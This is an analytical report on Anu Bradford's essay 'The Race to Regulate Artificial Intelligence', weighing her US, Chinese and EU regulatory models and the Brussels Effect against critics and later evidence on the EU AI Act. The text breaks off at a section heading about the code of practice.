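# Anu Bradford's "The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence": the argument and how it has held up

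## What does the essay argue, and what prompted it?

"The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" is an essay by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, on how the United States, China and the European Union were setting out to govern AI and whose rules the rest of the world would follow. *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine on international relations, published it online on June 27, 2023, according to Bradford's curriculum vitae (2026). Bradford describes a market-driven American approach, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. She treats the three powers as "digital empires" that compete to export their ways of governing technology. Much of the essay is about where that competition would lead, so it can now be checked against more than three years of events.

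Bradford studied law in Helsinki and at Harvard and has directed Columbia's European Legal Studies Center since 2012. In the preface to her 2020 book, she describes herself as both an insider and an outsider to the EU. Patrin (2021), who reviewed the book for the *European Journal of Legal Studies*, thought this position made Bradford a natural contributor to the study of EU power abroad.

### The situation in mid-2023

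OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the EU was close to adopting the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The draft attached duties to particular uses of AI, but the model behind ChatGPT could serve many purposes, both harmless and dangerous, and lawmakers had to decide late in the process what to do about it. In June 2023 the European Parliament passed its version of the draft as a negotiating position, with transparency requirements for generative AI. The member governments had yet to agree to a final text.

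China already had binding rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In April 2023 its government published draft rules on generative AI that made developers responsible for prohibited content, including content at odds with the Communist Party's political values.

The US had no comparable law. Its best-known federal document on AI was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary White House handbook published in October 2022. According to *The AI power paradox*, another 2023 essay on AI governance, politicians of both parties were calling for regulation, but many agreed with the Republican senator Ted Cruz that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing".

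The AI Act matters to almost every forecast in the essay. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the law now bans outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. They include software that sorts job applicants, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that works as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter. The Parliament and the member governments added it to the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

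Bradford was writing about a draft. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, dates to 8 July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those duties, and the rules for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2028. Much of what Bradford expected to influence the world therefore does not yet apply in Europe.

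### The two theses behind the essay

The Brussels Effect, the older of the essay's two ideas, is Bradford's name for the EU's power to set rules for world markets without coercion. The EU has this power because companies want access to its market. Bradford coined the phrase in a 2012 law review article of the same name, which used cases from competition law, privacy, health and the environment. The effect is de facto when companies choose, for business reasons, to apply EU rules outside the EU, and de jure when other governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

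In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, Bradford explains how companies' compliance with EU rules can lead other governments to adopt those rules. A company that exports to Europe changes its products to meet the EU rule. It then has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule, since otherwise domestic competitors that don't export avoid the cost. The idea extends the "California Effect", in which strict Californian standards spread to other US states because manufacturers preferred to build to one specification. Bradford adds conditions under which this can happen between countries, and market size is only one of them. In a 2021 interview with the *Revue Européenne du Droit*, she gave further reasons why governments copy EU law: it is detailed, it exists in many languages, and a country with a small civil service can borrow the work of a better-resourced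 regulator.

*Exporting Standards* makes two claims that are useful background for the AI essay. First, where the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails", and the outcome of a race between rival standards is settled in advance. Second, any limits to the EU's power will probably come from inside the EU, because other countries can do little to restrain it. Bradford's 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, applied the theory to online hate speech and argued that the EU's role as the world's regulator would probably outlive its gradual economic decline.

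The second thesis comes from the follow-up book, *Digital Empires*, published in September 2023, three months after the essay. The book is also the source of the essay's three models and imperial metaphor. It distinguishes "horizontal" battles, which the three powers fight with one another, from "vertical" ones, which each government fights with the technology companies in its own market. The essay is almost entirely about horizontal battles.

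These theses are somewhat harder to reconcile than the essay suggests. The Brussels Effect predicts convergence on EU rules, while *Digital Empires* leaves open which empire will prevail. Bradford leans further towards the second view in the essay's companion piece, "Whose AI Revolution?", which Project Syndicate published on September 1 and the Taipei Times (2023) reprinted. She writes there that most countries will probably "straddle" the three approaches and that no single blueprint for AI governance will emerge. The best way to reconcile the positions is in the 2014 article, where Bradford says that companies can converge on one rule while the great powers still disagree. Laws could then differ from country to country while the products sold there followed European rules. Bradford makes both points in the essay but does not connect them, though the connection affects what should count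 as success for the EU.

### How the argument runs

Bradford starts from the claim that governments will regulate AI according to values they already hold. The American market-driven model protects free speech and innovation and limits the government's role. The Chinese state-driven model promotes and controls technology to serve growth and Communist Party rule. The European rights-driven model uses binding law to protect fundamental rights, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains.

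Bradford then asks which model other countries will choose. The American model has produced great wealth, but she thinks its appeal is fading because people have seen companies abuse market power, exploit personal data and let disinformation spread. China offers infrastructure and surveillance technology through its Digital Silk Road, and authoritarian governments like its combination of innovation and political control. She calls the EU's model a "Goldilocks" alternative for governments that find the American model too permissive and the Chinese one too restrictive.

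The essay adds to Bradford's earlier work mainly by discussing generative AI. She had been arguing that China disproved the old belief that innovation needs political freedom. She says so in an interview that Project Syndicate's *Anu Bradford* page dates to the same day as the essay, and that *Financial Nigeria* carries in full. In the essay, she makes an exception for generative AI. She writes that China trailed the US in this field partly because censorship limits the data developers can use to train their models, so a free internet may be better for innovation "at least in this class of digital technology".

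She also proposes a new route for the Brussels Effect, through training data. She argues that developers who want to train on European data will fall under the AI Act even outside Europe, and that to escape it they would have to build entirely new algorithms without that data. Few developers would want to train a second model from scratch, so this would have been a powerful mechanism. But under the Act as adopted, training on European data does not by itself bring a developer under the law. Article 2 applies the Act to foreign developers when they put a system or model on the EU market, or when people in the EU use a system's output. That leaves the more familiar route, access to customers. Bradford's example of this route is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who threatened in May 2023 to withdraw ChatGPT from the EU over the coming rules and took the threat back within days.

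### The forecasts

This report draws six expectations from Bradford's essay. She did not number them, and she commits to some much more firmly than others.

1. The American model loses appeal abroad. Even so, the promise of growth and the difficulty of regulating a fast-moving technology "will likely cause some governments to opt for U.S.-style voluntary guidance".
2. The Chinese model gains ground among authoritarian governments, but generative AI "may shift their views" by showing that stricter control brings less innovation.
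3. Democracies emulate EU rules. Bradford names Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea among the governments already moving away from the market-driven framework.
4. Companies carry EU rules abroad, so that Europe "may well have a hand in shaping AI regulation" elsewhere, whether or not other governments legislate.
5. The US "may abandon its techno-libertarian approach" and move closer to the EU. Bradford gives three reasons: support for regulation at home is reaching a tipping point, and now includes prominent developers and researchers; the US may prefer writing rules jointly with the EU to having the EU regulate American companies alone; and both worry about China's growing influence.
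6. Demand for Chinese surveillance technology proves hard to curb. As more countries slide towards authoritarianism, the US and the EU "will struggle" to reduce it.

The sixth is the only one she states as a plain "will". The third mostly describes what she thought was already happening, and it is the easiest to check because it names countries. However, it is based on their digital regulation in general, and a country that had copied European privacy law might still decline to copy the AI Act. Bradford also qualified the third and fourth elsewhere, but not in the essay. In the interview of the same day, she warned that a European victory in the battle of values could be "a hollow one" if the EU failed to enforce its laws. In *Whose AI Revolution?*, she pointed to weak enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and to antitrust fines that had barely reduced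 Google's dominance.

Bradford seems to have had real doubts about the fifth forecast. In the essay she calls comprehensive American regulation "a distant prospect" and concedes that rivalry with China, lobbying and a dysfunctional Congress may prevent change. In the interview she thought that a federal privacy law and meaningful reform of the law shielding online platforms from liability for users' posts were both unlikely. In September she wrote that Congress "will likely remain deadlocked", with heated debates and no real action. She seems to have meant the fifth forecast as a possibility for American readers to take seriously, rather than the outcome she thought most probable.

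### What Bradford recommends

In that forecast, Bradford also mixes prediction with advice. She opens the essay by warning that the US must not stand aside while China and Europe settle the rules. Near the end, she calls the case for cooperation between the US and the EU "overwhelming", provided that American leaders really see the contest as one between democracies and autocracies. She wants the two to develop joint standards that promote innovation while protecting rights and democracy.

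Bradford supports this advice with the same three reasons that support the forecast. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, a later interview about *Digital Empires*, the interviewer asked why the US *must* align with the European model. Bradford cited public opinion, the EU's existing hold over American companies, and China as grounds for the US to change course, and said that regulating together with the Europeans would be "more desirable for Americans" than leaving the job to them. Only the shift in public opinion is a trend that might push a government to act. A government could recognise the other two reasons and still set them aside, for example because it preferred to fight EU rules rather than help write them.

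Bradford openly supported regulation. In the 2021 interview she had said she expected the EU to turn out to be "on the right side of history" and other jurisdictions to come round to the need for regulation. This suggests reading her fifth forecast with some caution, since it describes the future she was arguing for, but it is no reason to dismiss the forecasts. If the US went its own way, Bradford would have been too hopeful about American politics, but that wouldn't refute her case for cooperation.

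## How do the American, Chinese and European models differ, and how well do the labels fit?

The essay only sketches the three models, while *Digital Empires* gives each a chapter. In an article drawn from the book, Bradford distinguishes the models by what each government wants from technology and how far it trusts markets to deliver it. The table combines her account with the AI measures each government had in place in mid-2023.

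| | Market-driven (US) | State-driven (China) | Rights-driven (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Free speech, a free internet and innovation | Technological dominance, social stability and Communist Party rule | Fundamental rights, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains |
| View of the state | It should stand back, because intervention harms both markets and liberty | It should direct technology and use it for control, surveillance and propaganda | It should intervene, because markets alone do not protect rights |
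| AI measures in mid-2023 | Voluntary Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; draft rules on generative AI | Draft AI Act |
| Influence abroad | Private power, through companies | Infrastructure power, through networks and equipment | Regulatory power, through law |

Americans who oppose regulation often argue that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans, in Bradford's account, worry more that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy or their users' rights. American policy also treats free speech as the fundamental right, whereas EU law weighs it against other rights, such as dignity and privacy.

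The Chinese model is harder to place on a scale from little regulation to much. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, observes that until recently China let its technology companies grow with few constraints, much as the US did. The government then came to see the largest companies as too powerful and used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent. Bradford counts this crackdown as state-driven too, because it increased the state's control over the digital economy. The label therefore means that the state decides how much freedom companies have, whether that is a little or a lot.

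### Companies, networks and laws

American influence abroad comes mainly through companies. Bradford notes that 40% of the world's population had a Facebook account in 2022. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations helped by pressing other governments not to regulate or censor the internet, a policy known as the internet freedom agenda. Bradford argues that the companies' success then undermined the American model behind it. Her examples include Myanmar, where Meta admitted failing to remove Facebook posts in which military and radical Buddhist groups called for genocide against the Rohingya. But a country can reject American ideas about regulation and still use American products, so the companies' power may well outlast the model's appeal.

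Chinese influence depends on equipment and credit. Digital Silk Road projects include telephone networks and data centres. Pakistan, for example, chose Huawei as its 5G supplier without competitive bidding, in return for a $124.7 million loan on which a Chinese state bank waived most of the interest. Buyers tend to keep buying Chinese equipment because it works readily with the Chinese networks they already have. Countries can buy it without admiring Chinese politics. When American officials warned Malaysia about Huawei, its former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad asked what there was to spy on in Malaysia.

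The EU has no companies or networks on this scale, and its influence comes from the Brussels Effect. That influence takes little effort to exercise, but it depends on the content of EU law and on companies wanting to sell in Europe.

### Battles with companies and between states

*Digital Empires* describes two kinds of battle, horizontal ones between governments and vertical ones between governments and companies. The essay concentrates on the horizontal battles, such as American and Chinese restrictions on trade in chips and raw materials, and mostly leaves out the vertical ones. One vertical battle came in 2024, when Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

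Bradford thinks battles between governments and technology companies, which she calls vertical, can grow into horizontal battles between governments. The Chicago law professor Aziz Huq finds this only partly right in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), the fullest critique of the book. European attempts to tax American technology companies did lead to negotiations between governments, but the conflict between the US and China over technology exports and 5G did not develop this way.

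More recent events favour Bradford on this point. *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (Tuchtfeld, 2025) describes how the second Trump administration took up American companies' complaints about EU law and threatened countermeasures if the EU penalised them. Tuchtfeld adds that vertical battles, those between companies and governments, can protect citizens. American companies used to resist some government surveillance in court, though Tuchtfeld thinks they have now given up. Bradford's essay leaves vertical battles out, which makes the American choice look simpler than it is. It presents the US as deciding whether to join forces with the EU, but American companies can also press their government to fight EU rules.

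Tuchtfeld also notes that the book lacks a chapter on conflict between China and the EU. This is odd, because Bradford argues that the more consequential choice for the world is now between the European and Chinese regimes.

### Do ideas explain what governments do?

Huq's main objection is that Bradford traces each model to a belief about markets, the state or the individual but says little about how such beliefs become policy when companies, voters and officials want different things. Huq also finds a tension in the argument. The beliefs have to be stable enough to produce three lasting models, yet Bradford's forecast that other countries will turn away from the American model depends on beliefs changing after a series of scandals.

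Huq would start with the interests of elites that span government and business, and how military, energy and financial rivalry limits them. On this view, the American government and its technology companies depend on each other, while China's party-state puts its own survival ahead of its companies. The EU regulates freely because it has few large technology companies to object and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. If Huq is right, the EU would regulate less eagerly once it had more AI companies of its own.

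Bradford explains policy by both values and interests. The essay opens by tracing the three approaches to "distinct values and incentives". Two of her three reasons for expecting American policy to change, Europe's influence over American companies and rivalry with China, are about interests. The criticism therefore applies more to the labels than to the forecasts.

Huq then tests each label against what governments do. The American government, he argues, has never really left the market alone. Military spending helped to create Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making chips in the United States. The government has also used American companies' central place in the world's communications and payment networks to spy on other countries or cut them off. The subsidies are limited evidence against the American label, because Bradford's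 models are about regulation, and a government can subsidise companies generously while placing few duties on them. Export controls are stronger evidence, because they restrict what companies may sell and to whom, and a belief in free markets does not explain them.

Much of Huq's evidence on Europe is about enforcement. He cites the campaign group noyb, which reported that about 85% of complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were still undecided five years after the law took effect. He also cites a 2021 study in which the law cut the personal data that companies captured by about a tenth but made the remaining users easier to track. He points out that European integration began as an economic project and that its early treaties did not mention individual rights. Huq concludes that American and European privacy law differ in emphasis rather than in kind.

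That conclusion is harder to defend for AI, since the US had no federal equivalent of the draft AI Act. Weak enforcement of the Act could still narrow the difference between the US and the EU. Huq cites the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who warn that the Act leaves much of the judgement about risk to companies and to standards bodies that industry dominates.

Huq accepts the Chinese label but changes what defines it. Almost every government wants growth and stability, so Huq instead distinguishes China by its regular use of digital surveillance and censorship on the whole population for political control. Chinese governments watched and censored their people long before the internet, which supports Bradford's view that old ideas about the state shape the use of new technology.

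### Central tendencies and hard cases

In her book, Bradford answers most of these examples by presenting the labels as central tendencies, and she records many of the exceptions herself, including American subsidies. Huq accepts that this makes the scheme more plausible, but he says it also makes the scheme harder to test, because Bradford can concede any counterexample and keep the label. A label should at least help predict what a government does next, and three awkward cases give some idea of when it can.

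Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive AI laws in the US in May 2024. According to Huq, it resembles the EU's AI Act in sorting AI systems by risk and attaching duties accordingly. The labels are a poor guide to how a law is built. The "rights-driven" EU organised its main AI law around risk, while the best-known AI document from the "market-driven" US, the White House Blueprint, started from a list of rights that people should have. The labels also describe national governments, and a model based on Congress's inaction is little help in predicting what American states will do. Huq makes a similar complaint about privacy, where state attorneys general have been active enforcers.

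China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrows terms from the GDPR. Huq takes this as a sign that one law can serve both the state and individuals, and cites the legal scholar Mark Jia. Jia found that the party-state uses privacy law to calm public anger over data abuse and present itself as privacy's protector. Bradford answers that China followed the European text only as far as it suited the party-state. The "state-driven" label fits fairly well here, because it would lead one to expect a government to copy foreign law selectively, for its own purposes.

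The third case is spyware, which European countries including Greece, Hungary and Spain have used against political opponents. This is a serious exception because it concerns the rights that the European model is supposed to put first. It suggests that the label "rights-driven" fits the EU's treatment of companies much better than it fits European governments' treatment of their own critics. The AI Act is similarly limited, as it does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

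### Countries outside the three empires

Huq also criticises the book for neglecting Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. It treats smaller countries mainly as territory for the great powers to win, although many were writing their own digital rules. Huq cites India's 2023 data protection law and the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. He is less convincing when he uses Singapore and Canada to dispute Bradford's statement that the EU's AI proposal was the first of its kind. Singapore's 2019 framework is voluntary, and Canada's bill came a year after the European proposal.

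Tuchtfeld proposes Brazil and India as further models. In Brazil, the courts have led. In 2019 the Supreme Court opened an inquiry into false news and attacks on its judges, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes later ordered the removal of thousands of social media posts. When X, formerly Twitter, blocked some material only inside Brazil, he ordered X to remove it worldwide, and he later banned the platform in Brazil for disobeying such orders. India has focused on public infrastructure. The "India Stack" is a set of open standards and software components for services such as digital identity and payments, and European projects such as the EuroStack now use it as a reference point.

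Neither example is about AI rules, so they do not add a fourth and fifth model of AI regulation, but they do show that Europe can be influenced by others as well as influence them. Bradford's essay treats Brazil as a follower of the EU, while Tuchtfeld suggests that European policymakers could learn from Brazil.

Bradford expects democracies to converge on the European model, and Huq finds two predictions in this. Democracies may copy particular EU laws, or they may simply regulate more than they used to. The neglect of other countries makes it harder to settle which prediction is right. If governments act because they have lost faith in the American model, they have a reason to regulate but no special reason to copy Europe. An AI law that a country designs for itself would therefore support the second prediction and count against the first. Bradford predicts the first for other democracies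 and something closer to the second for the US. The two are easy to confuse because a determined reader can find similarities to EU law in almost any digital law. Huq thinks someone could do this even with the Malabo Convention, which differs from EU law on most points.

### Is the European model the "Goldilocks" choice?

Bradford's "Goldilocks" image relies on a single scale from permissive to restrictive, but China and the EU restrict different things. China's strictest controls are on citizens, through censorship and surveillance, whereas EU digital law mainly restricts companies. A government could want both kinds of control, or neither. It may also care more about money than about either. Huq asks how likely a small country is to turn down Chinese subsidies for the sake of a European privacy rule, and Pakistan's choice of Huawei suggests that some will take the subsidies.

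The most common objection to the European model is that its rules hold back innovation too much. *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (*The Regulatory Review*, 2025) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the EU it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulation. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's burden falls mostly on American companies because they supply most of Europe's AI, and that this helps China. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, less than 5% of it from AI.

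These figures measure how exposed the companies are, but do not show that any company has cut its research. The 7% ceiling also applies only to banned practices, and the limit for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3%. Nagrath's argument is a reason for American officials to dislike the Act, but is less relevant to whether Brazil or South Korea should copy it.

Those countries have more reason to worry about Europe's own record. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American companies. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) reads Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness as linking overregulation to weak economic performance, including start-ups' difficulty growing.

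Bradford accepts that the gap exists but attributes it mainly to four other causes:

- a fragmented digital market, which makes it hard to expand across the EU;
- underdeveloped capital markets, which leave growing companies short of funds;
- harsh bankruptcy laws, which discourage risk;
- the lack of an immigration policy that seeks out foreign talent.

In a later summary, Bradford adds less flexible labour markets.

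Bradford's evidence shows that regulation doesn't fully explain Europe's lag in technology. Google and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, though critics can point to the EU's earlier data protection directive of 1995. The first cause she gives, a divided European market, is itself partly a result of regulation, because national rules differ. Bradford and her critics can therefore both cite start-ups that fail to grow as support for their explanations.

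The article is much less persuasive as a case that regulation costs little. Bradford reports that large American companies had spent about $7.8 billion on complying with the GDPR by May 2018, and that the burden is heavier, relative to size, for small companies. She also cites a 2022 study that linked the law to the disappearance of many apps from Google's store, although she objects that some of these may have been copies of other apps. She responds with the "Porter hypothesis", the economist Michael Porter's argument that strict rules can push companies into profitable inventions. Her main example is Apple, which began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them and saw its own advertising revenue rise. But Bradford describes Apple's privacy practices as partly a deliberate business strategy, so they are weak evidence for the effects of law. She also counts better privacy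 as a "social innovation". Better privacy is a real benefit, but it doesn't answer critics worried about new products and growth.

Bradford wrote in the March 2024 draft of her article that it is "too early" for definite conclusions about AI. That is still largely true, because the EU AI Act's main high-risk duties do not yet apply. They cannot have caused much of Europe's present lag in AI, except by discouraging companies in advance. A country that copied the Act would take on its compliance costs, but not Europe's bankruptcy laws or divided market. If Bradford is right about the causes of Europe's lag, the Act should hold back AI in that country less than Europe's record suggests.

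## Do AI companies apply European rules outside Europe?

Bradford's fourth forecast, that companies would carry EU rules abroad, does not depend on other governments. It does depend on several conditions, which the essay leaves out. In the 2021 interview, Bradford listed five and said that a regulator needs all of them:

- a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave;
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to write and enforce rules;
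- the political will to make those rules strict;
- inelastic targets, which cannot move away from the rules as capital can (consumers stay where they are);
- non-divisibility, meaning that companies find it costly or difficult to split their products by market.

Bradford thinks non-divisibility is the most important part of the theory, because it explains why a company that obeys EU rules in Europe would also follow them elsewhere. The company may do so for legal, technical or economic reasons. A global merger, for example, cannot go ahead in some countries and not in others. Some companies also keep a single standard for the sake of their reputation.

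### Testing the conditions on AI

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, tested all five conditions on a near-final text of the AI Act. Market size was the easiest to meet, since the EU has about 450 million consumers and its businesses and public bodies buy AI too. But a large market spreads rules only if the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks AI differs here from earlier digital services, because many countries now want national companies to build models trained on their own languages. A national supplier that never sells in Europe has no business reason to follow EU law. This is probably more of a future concern, since few companies can afford to train the largest models.

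Almada and Radu also credit the EU with regulatory capacity, since it has hired AI experts and can draw on decades of experience with product safety law. But they wrote before the EU had enforced any of the Act, and its record of enforcing the GDPR is a reason to doubt that capacity.

The Act is stricter for some AI systems than for others. It mostly requires disclosure for systems that are neither banned nor high-risk, and some governments have proposed tougher rules, for example on the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Strictness also isn't enough by itself, since companies don't apply China's stricter rules on online speech to the rest of the world. Bradford's explanation is that companies want to be associated with the values in EU rules. This seems right, but it adds something close to a sixth condition.

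A developer that sells in Europe cannot avoid the Act by moving its head office, but it may have some room to avoid the heaviest duties. Providers can declare that a system in a sensitive field does not pose a high risk, and no authority has to confirm this. Providers of general-purpose models have less room, because the Commission or fixed thresholds, such as the amount of computing used in training, determine which models are subject to the heaviest duties.

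The result for non-divisibility is the most mixed. A company can drop a banned practice in Europe and continue it elsewhere, and suppliers to public authorities already tailor their systems to each customer. Large general-purpose models are much harder to split by market because they cost so much to train. Many smaller companies also build their products on these models, so a change to one model can affect many products.

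### A worldwide model and a local hiring tool

A company has a business reason to apply an EU rule worldwide when keeping a separate version for Europe would cost more than following the rule in the rest of the world, including any sales lost there.

Suppose a developer serves one chatbot model to the whole world. If EU law requires tests for serious risks, the developer has to test the model only once, so C is close to zero, while D includes the cost of training and maintaining a second model. Users everywhere therefore get the tested model. Another rule on the same chatbot can have a different result. If the EU requires a label on the chatbot's answers, the developer can show it only to users in Europe, and D falls to the cost of checking where a user is.

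The policy researcher Alex Engler described a contrasting case for the Brookings Institution in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). A developer of hiring software builds separate models for different jobs, and often for different countries because of language. D is close to zero because the versions already exist, but C is larger because careful data collection, testing and human oversight cost money for every model. Engler expected such a developer to follow the Act mainly in Europe. It might still keep automatic logs everywhere, since a logging system is cheap to extend once built.

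LinkedIn also uses AI for hiring, but it trains its models on a single international network of users and would find it hard to separate out the European part. Engler therefore expected any changes to apply more or less to the whole platform. Both LinkedIn and the local hiring tool may count as high-risk under the Act, so the legal category is a poor guide to whether a rule will spread, and the way a company builds and sells its product is a better one.

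### Does European training data bring a developer under the Act?

The essay's training-data route does not match Article 2 of the Act, which looks at where a developer offers its system and where people use the output. Three cases show the difference:

- A developer in California trains a model on French newspapers but offers it only in the US, and nobody uses its output in the EU. The Act does not apply.
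- Another developer uses no European data but offers its chatbot in Germany. The Act applies.
- A recruiter in Ohio runs a screening tool on American servers to choose staff for an office in Madrid. The Act applies, because the employer uses the output in the EU.

The Commission's 2021 proposal already used the market and output tests, so later amendments do not explain Bradford's mistake. Her description better fits the GDPR, which can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.

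Developers that enter the European market do face rules on training data. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. This duty is the closest the Act comes to Bradford's mechanism, but a developer could avoid it by staying out of the EU, without retraining its models.

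The output test applies the Act to some companies outside the EU, but that legal obligation isn't itself a Brussels Effect. The recruiter in Ohio has to follow the Act when hiring for the job in Madrid. There would be a de facto Brussels Effect only if it also followed the Act when hiring for an office in Ohio.

Sam Altman threatened to pull ChatGPT out of the EU but soon dropped the threat amid sharp criticism from European lawmakers. This supports the condition on market size, since even a company with a very popular product did not leave. However, the law was still a draft, so OpenAI had nothing to comply with yet, and a threat to leave can also be a way of bargaining over the text. Altman's reversal also did not show whether OpenAI would treat users elsewhere the same way as users in Europe.

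### What researchers expected

Like Engler's forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predates ChatGPT and deals with the Act in draft. They expected a de facto effect for parts of the law, particularly among large American companies with high-risk systems. They thought it likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. Their main reason for expecting the effect was the cost of keeping two versions of a product, since a developer may have to split it early in its design and then maintain two sets of technology. They considered a rival "Beijing Effect" less likely, partly because companies often make separate products for China already.

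Engler expected a more limited effect. Foreign makers of products such as medical devices and industrial machinery would probably adopt the rules across their production lines, but they would also influence those rules through international standards bodies, so the EU would not set its requirements alone. He expected websites everywhere to carry a notice when visitors were talking to a chatbot, because adding one costs almost nothing. Phone apps might not, since companies often make national versions of them anyway.

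The two forecasts differ mostly in emphasis. One of the few clear differences is over software for managing workers, where Engler thought a vendor might comply everywhere or might charge European customers more. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI, so it is too early to say who was right about it. Siegmann and Anderljung deserve credit for noticing that the draft left out general-purpose models, that lawmakers might add rules for them, and that these models could show the effect too.

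Almada and Radu, both at the European University Institute, also expected the Act to have a limited effect abroad, and they argue that this effect could weaken European values instead of spreading them. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as a product safety law, under its power to regulate the single market. Product safety law measures risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This method suits a machine that might injure someone, but it works less well for rights that are hard to quantify or for small harms that add up.

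Almada and Radu worry that companies and the public would see compliance with the Act as enough and pay less attention to other harms to rights. This is a good reason not to treat the spread of EU rules as the spread of the rights-driven model, but a weaker reason to think the Act would leave people abroad worse off. That depends on what companies would otherwise have done, and in a country with no AI law, partial protection may still be an improvement.

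### How many companies cite the Act?

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on what companies now say. It covers 2,972 companies, mostly large, in 11 sectors. A language model read their public documents and recorded an answer only where the text was explicit, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article on the same data, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

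The percentages are based on small numbers of companies. About 386 companies follow a framework, and about 205 of those cite the Act. Of those 205, about 96 are from outside the EU, roughly 3% of the whole sample.

The 47% share also depends a lot on which companies were sampled, since most of them are not European. The sample has 676 companies from Europe outside the UK, some of them Swiss or Norwegian, so the roughly 109 EU companies that cite the Act are at least 16% of the EU companies in the sample. Among companies from elsewhere, at most about 4% cite it.

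Hajdari's article opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have "no legal obligation" to follow it. These companies have their headquarters outside the EU, but the Act can still bind them because, as Hajdari later explains, it covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. A Japanese company that sells an AI system in Germany has the same duties there as a German provider. American companies are the largest national group, at 35% of the non-EU total, and more than half of them are in information technology. Many probably sell in Europe, in which case they may be citing a law that already binds them.

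Citing the Act in an annual report also does not show that a company complies with it, and the main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The data suggest that the Act is the best-known reference point for companies that name one. But they cannot show a de facto Brussels Effect, because they do not record whether a company follows the Act in countries where it doesn't have to.

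### The "Brussels shield"

Privacy is a useful comparison because the GDPR is one of Bradford's best examples and researchers can observe what websites do in different countries. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 of the world's most popular websites in January 2025 from servers in ten countries, two of them in the EU. They counted connections to advertising, analytics and social media trackers without clicking on any cookie banners. Their comparison uses the 420 sites that loaded in every country.

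The same sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. The companies behind them were clearly able to track people less, but many did so only where EU law applied. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield" because the law protects people in the EU but does much less for anyone else.

Cookie banners spread further. The researchers found that 119 of the sites, or 28%, showed them in all ten countries, which they read as a moderate Brussels Effect. Another 72 sites showed banners in exactly two countries, and for 68 of these the two were Germany and Spain. The 28% may overstate the effect, because nearly all privacy laws require some notice, and a banner in Brazil may be due to Brazilian law. The study also cannot prove that the law caused the difference in tracking, but its results fit the comparison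 of costs well. A banner is cheap to show everywhere, while reducing tracking costs advertising revenue, so companies have a reason to reduce tracking only where they must.

Companies have also split AI products between Europe and other markets. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that is optimistic about the Act, concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules with Europe-specific versions of their products. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Later that year, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that can read images.

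Neither case was mainly about the AI Act, but Meta's decision weakens the argument that it costs too much to make separate versions of a large model for different markets. Meta released one model and withheld it from Europe, so it did not have to train a second. Leaving Europe out is much easier for a single free product than for a company's whole European business.

### Who signed the code of practice?

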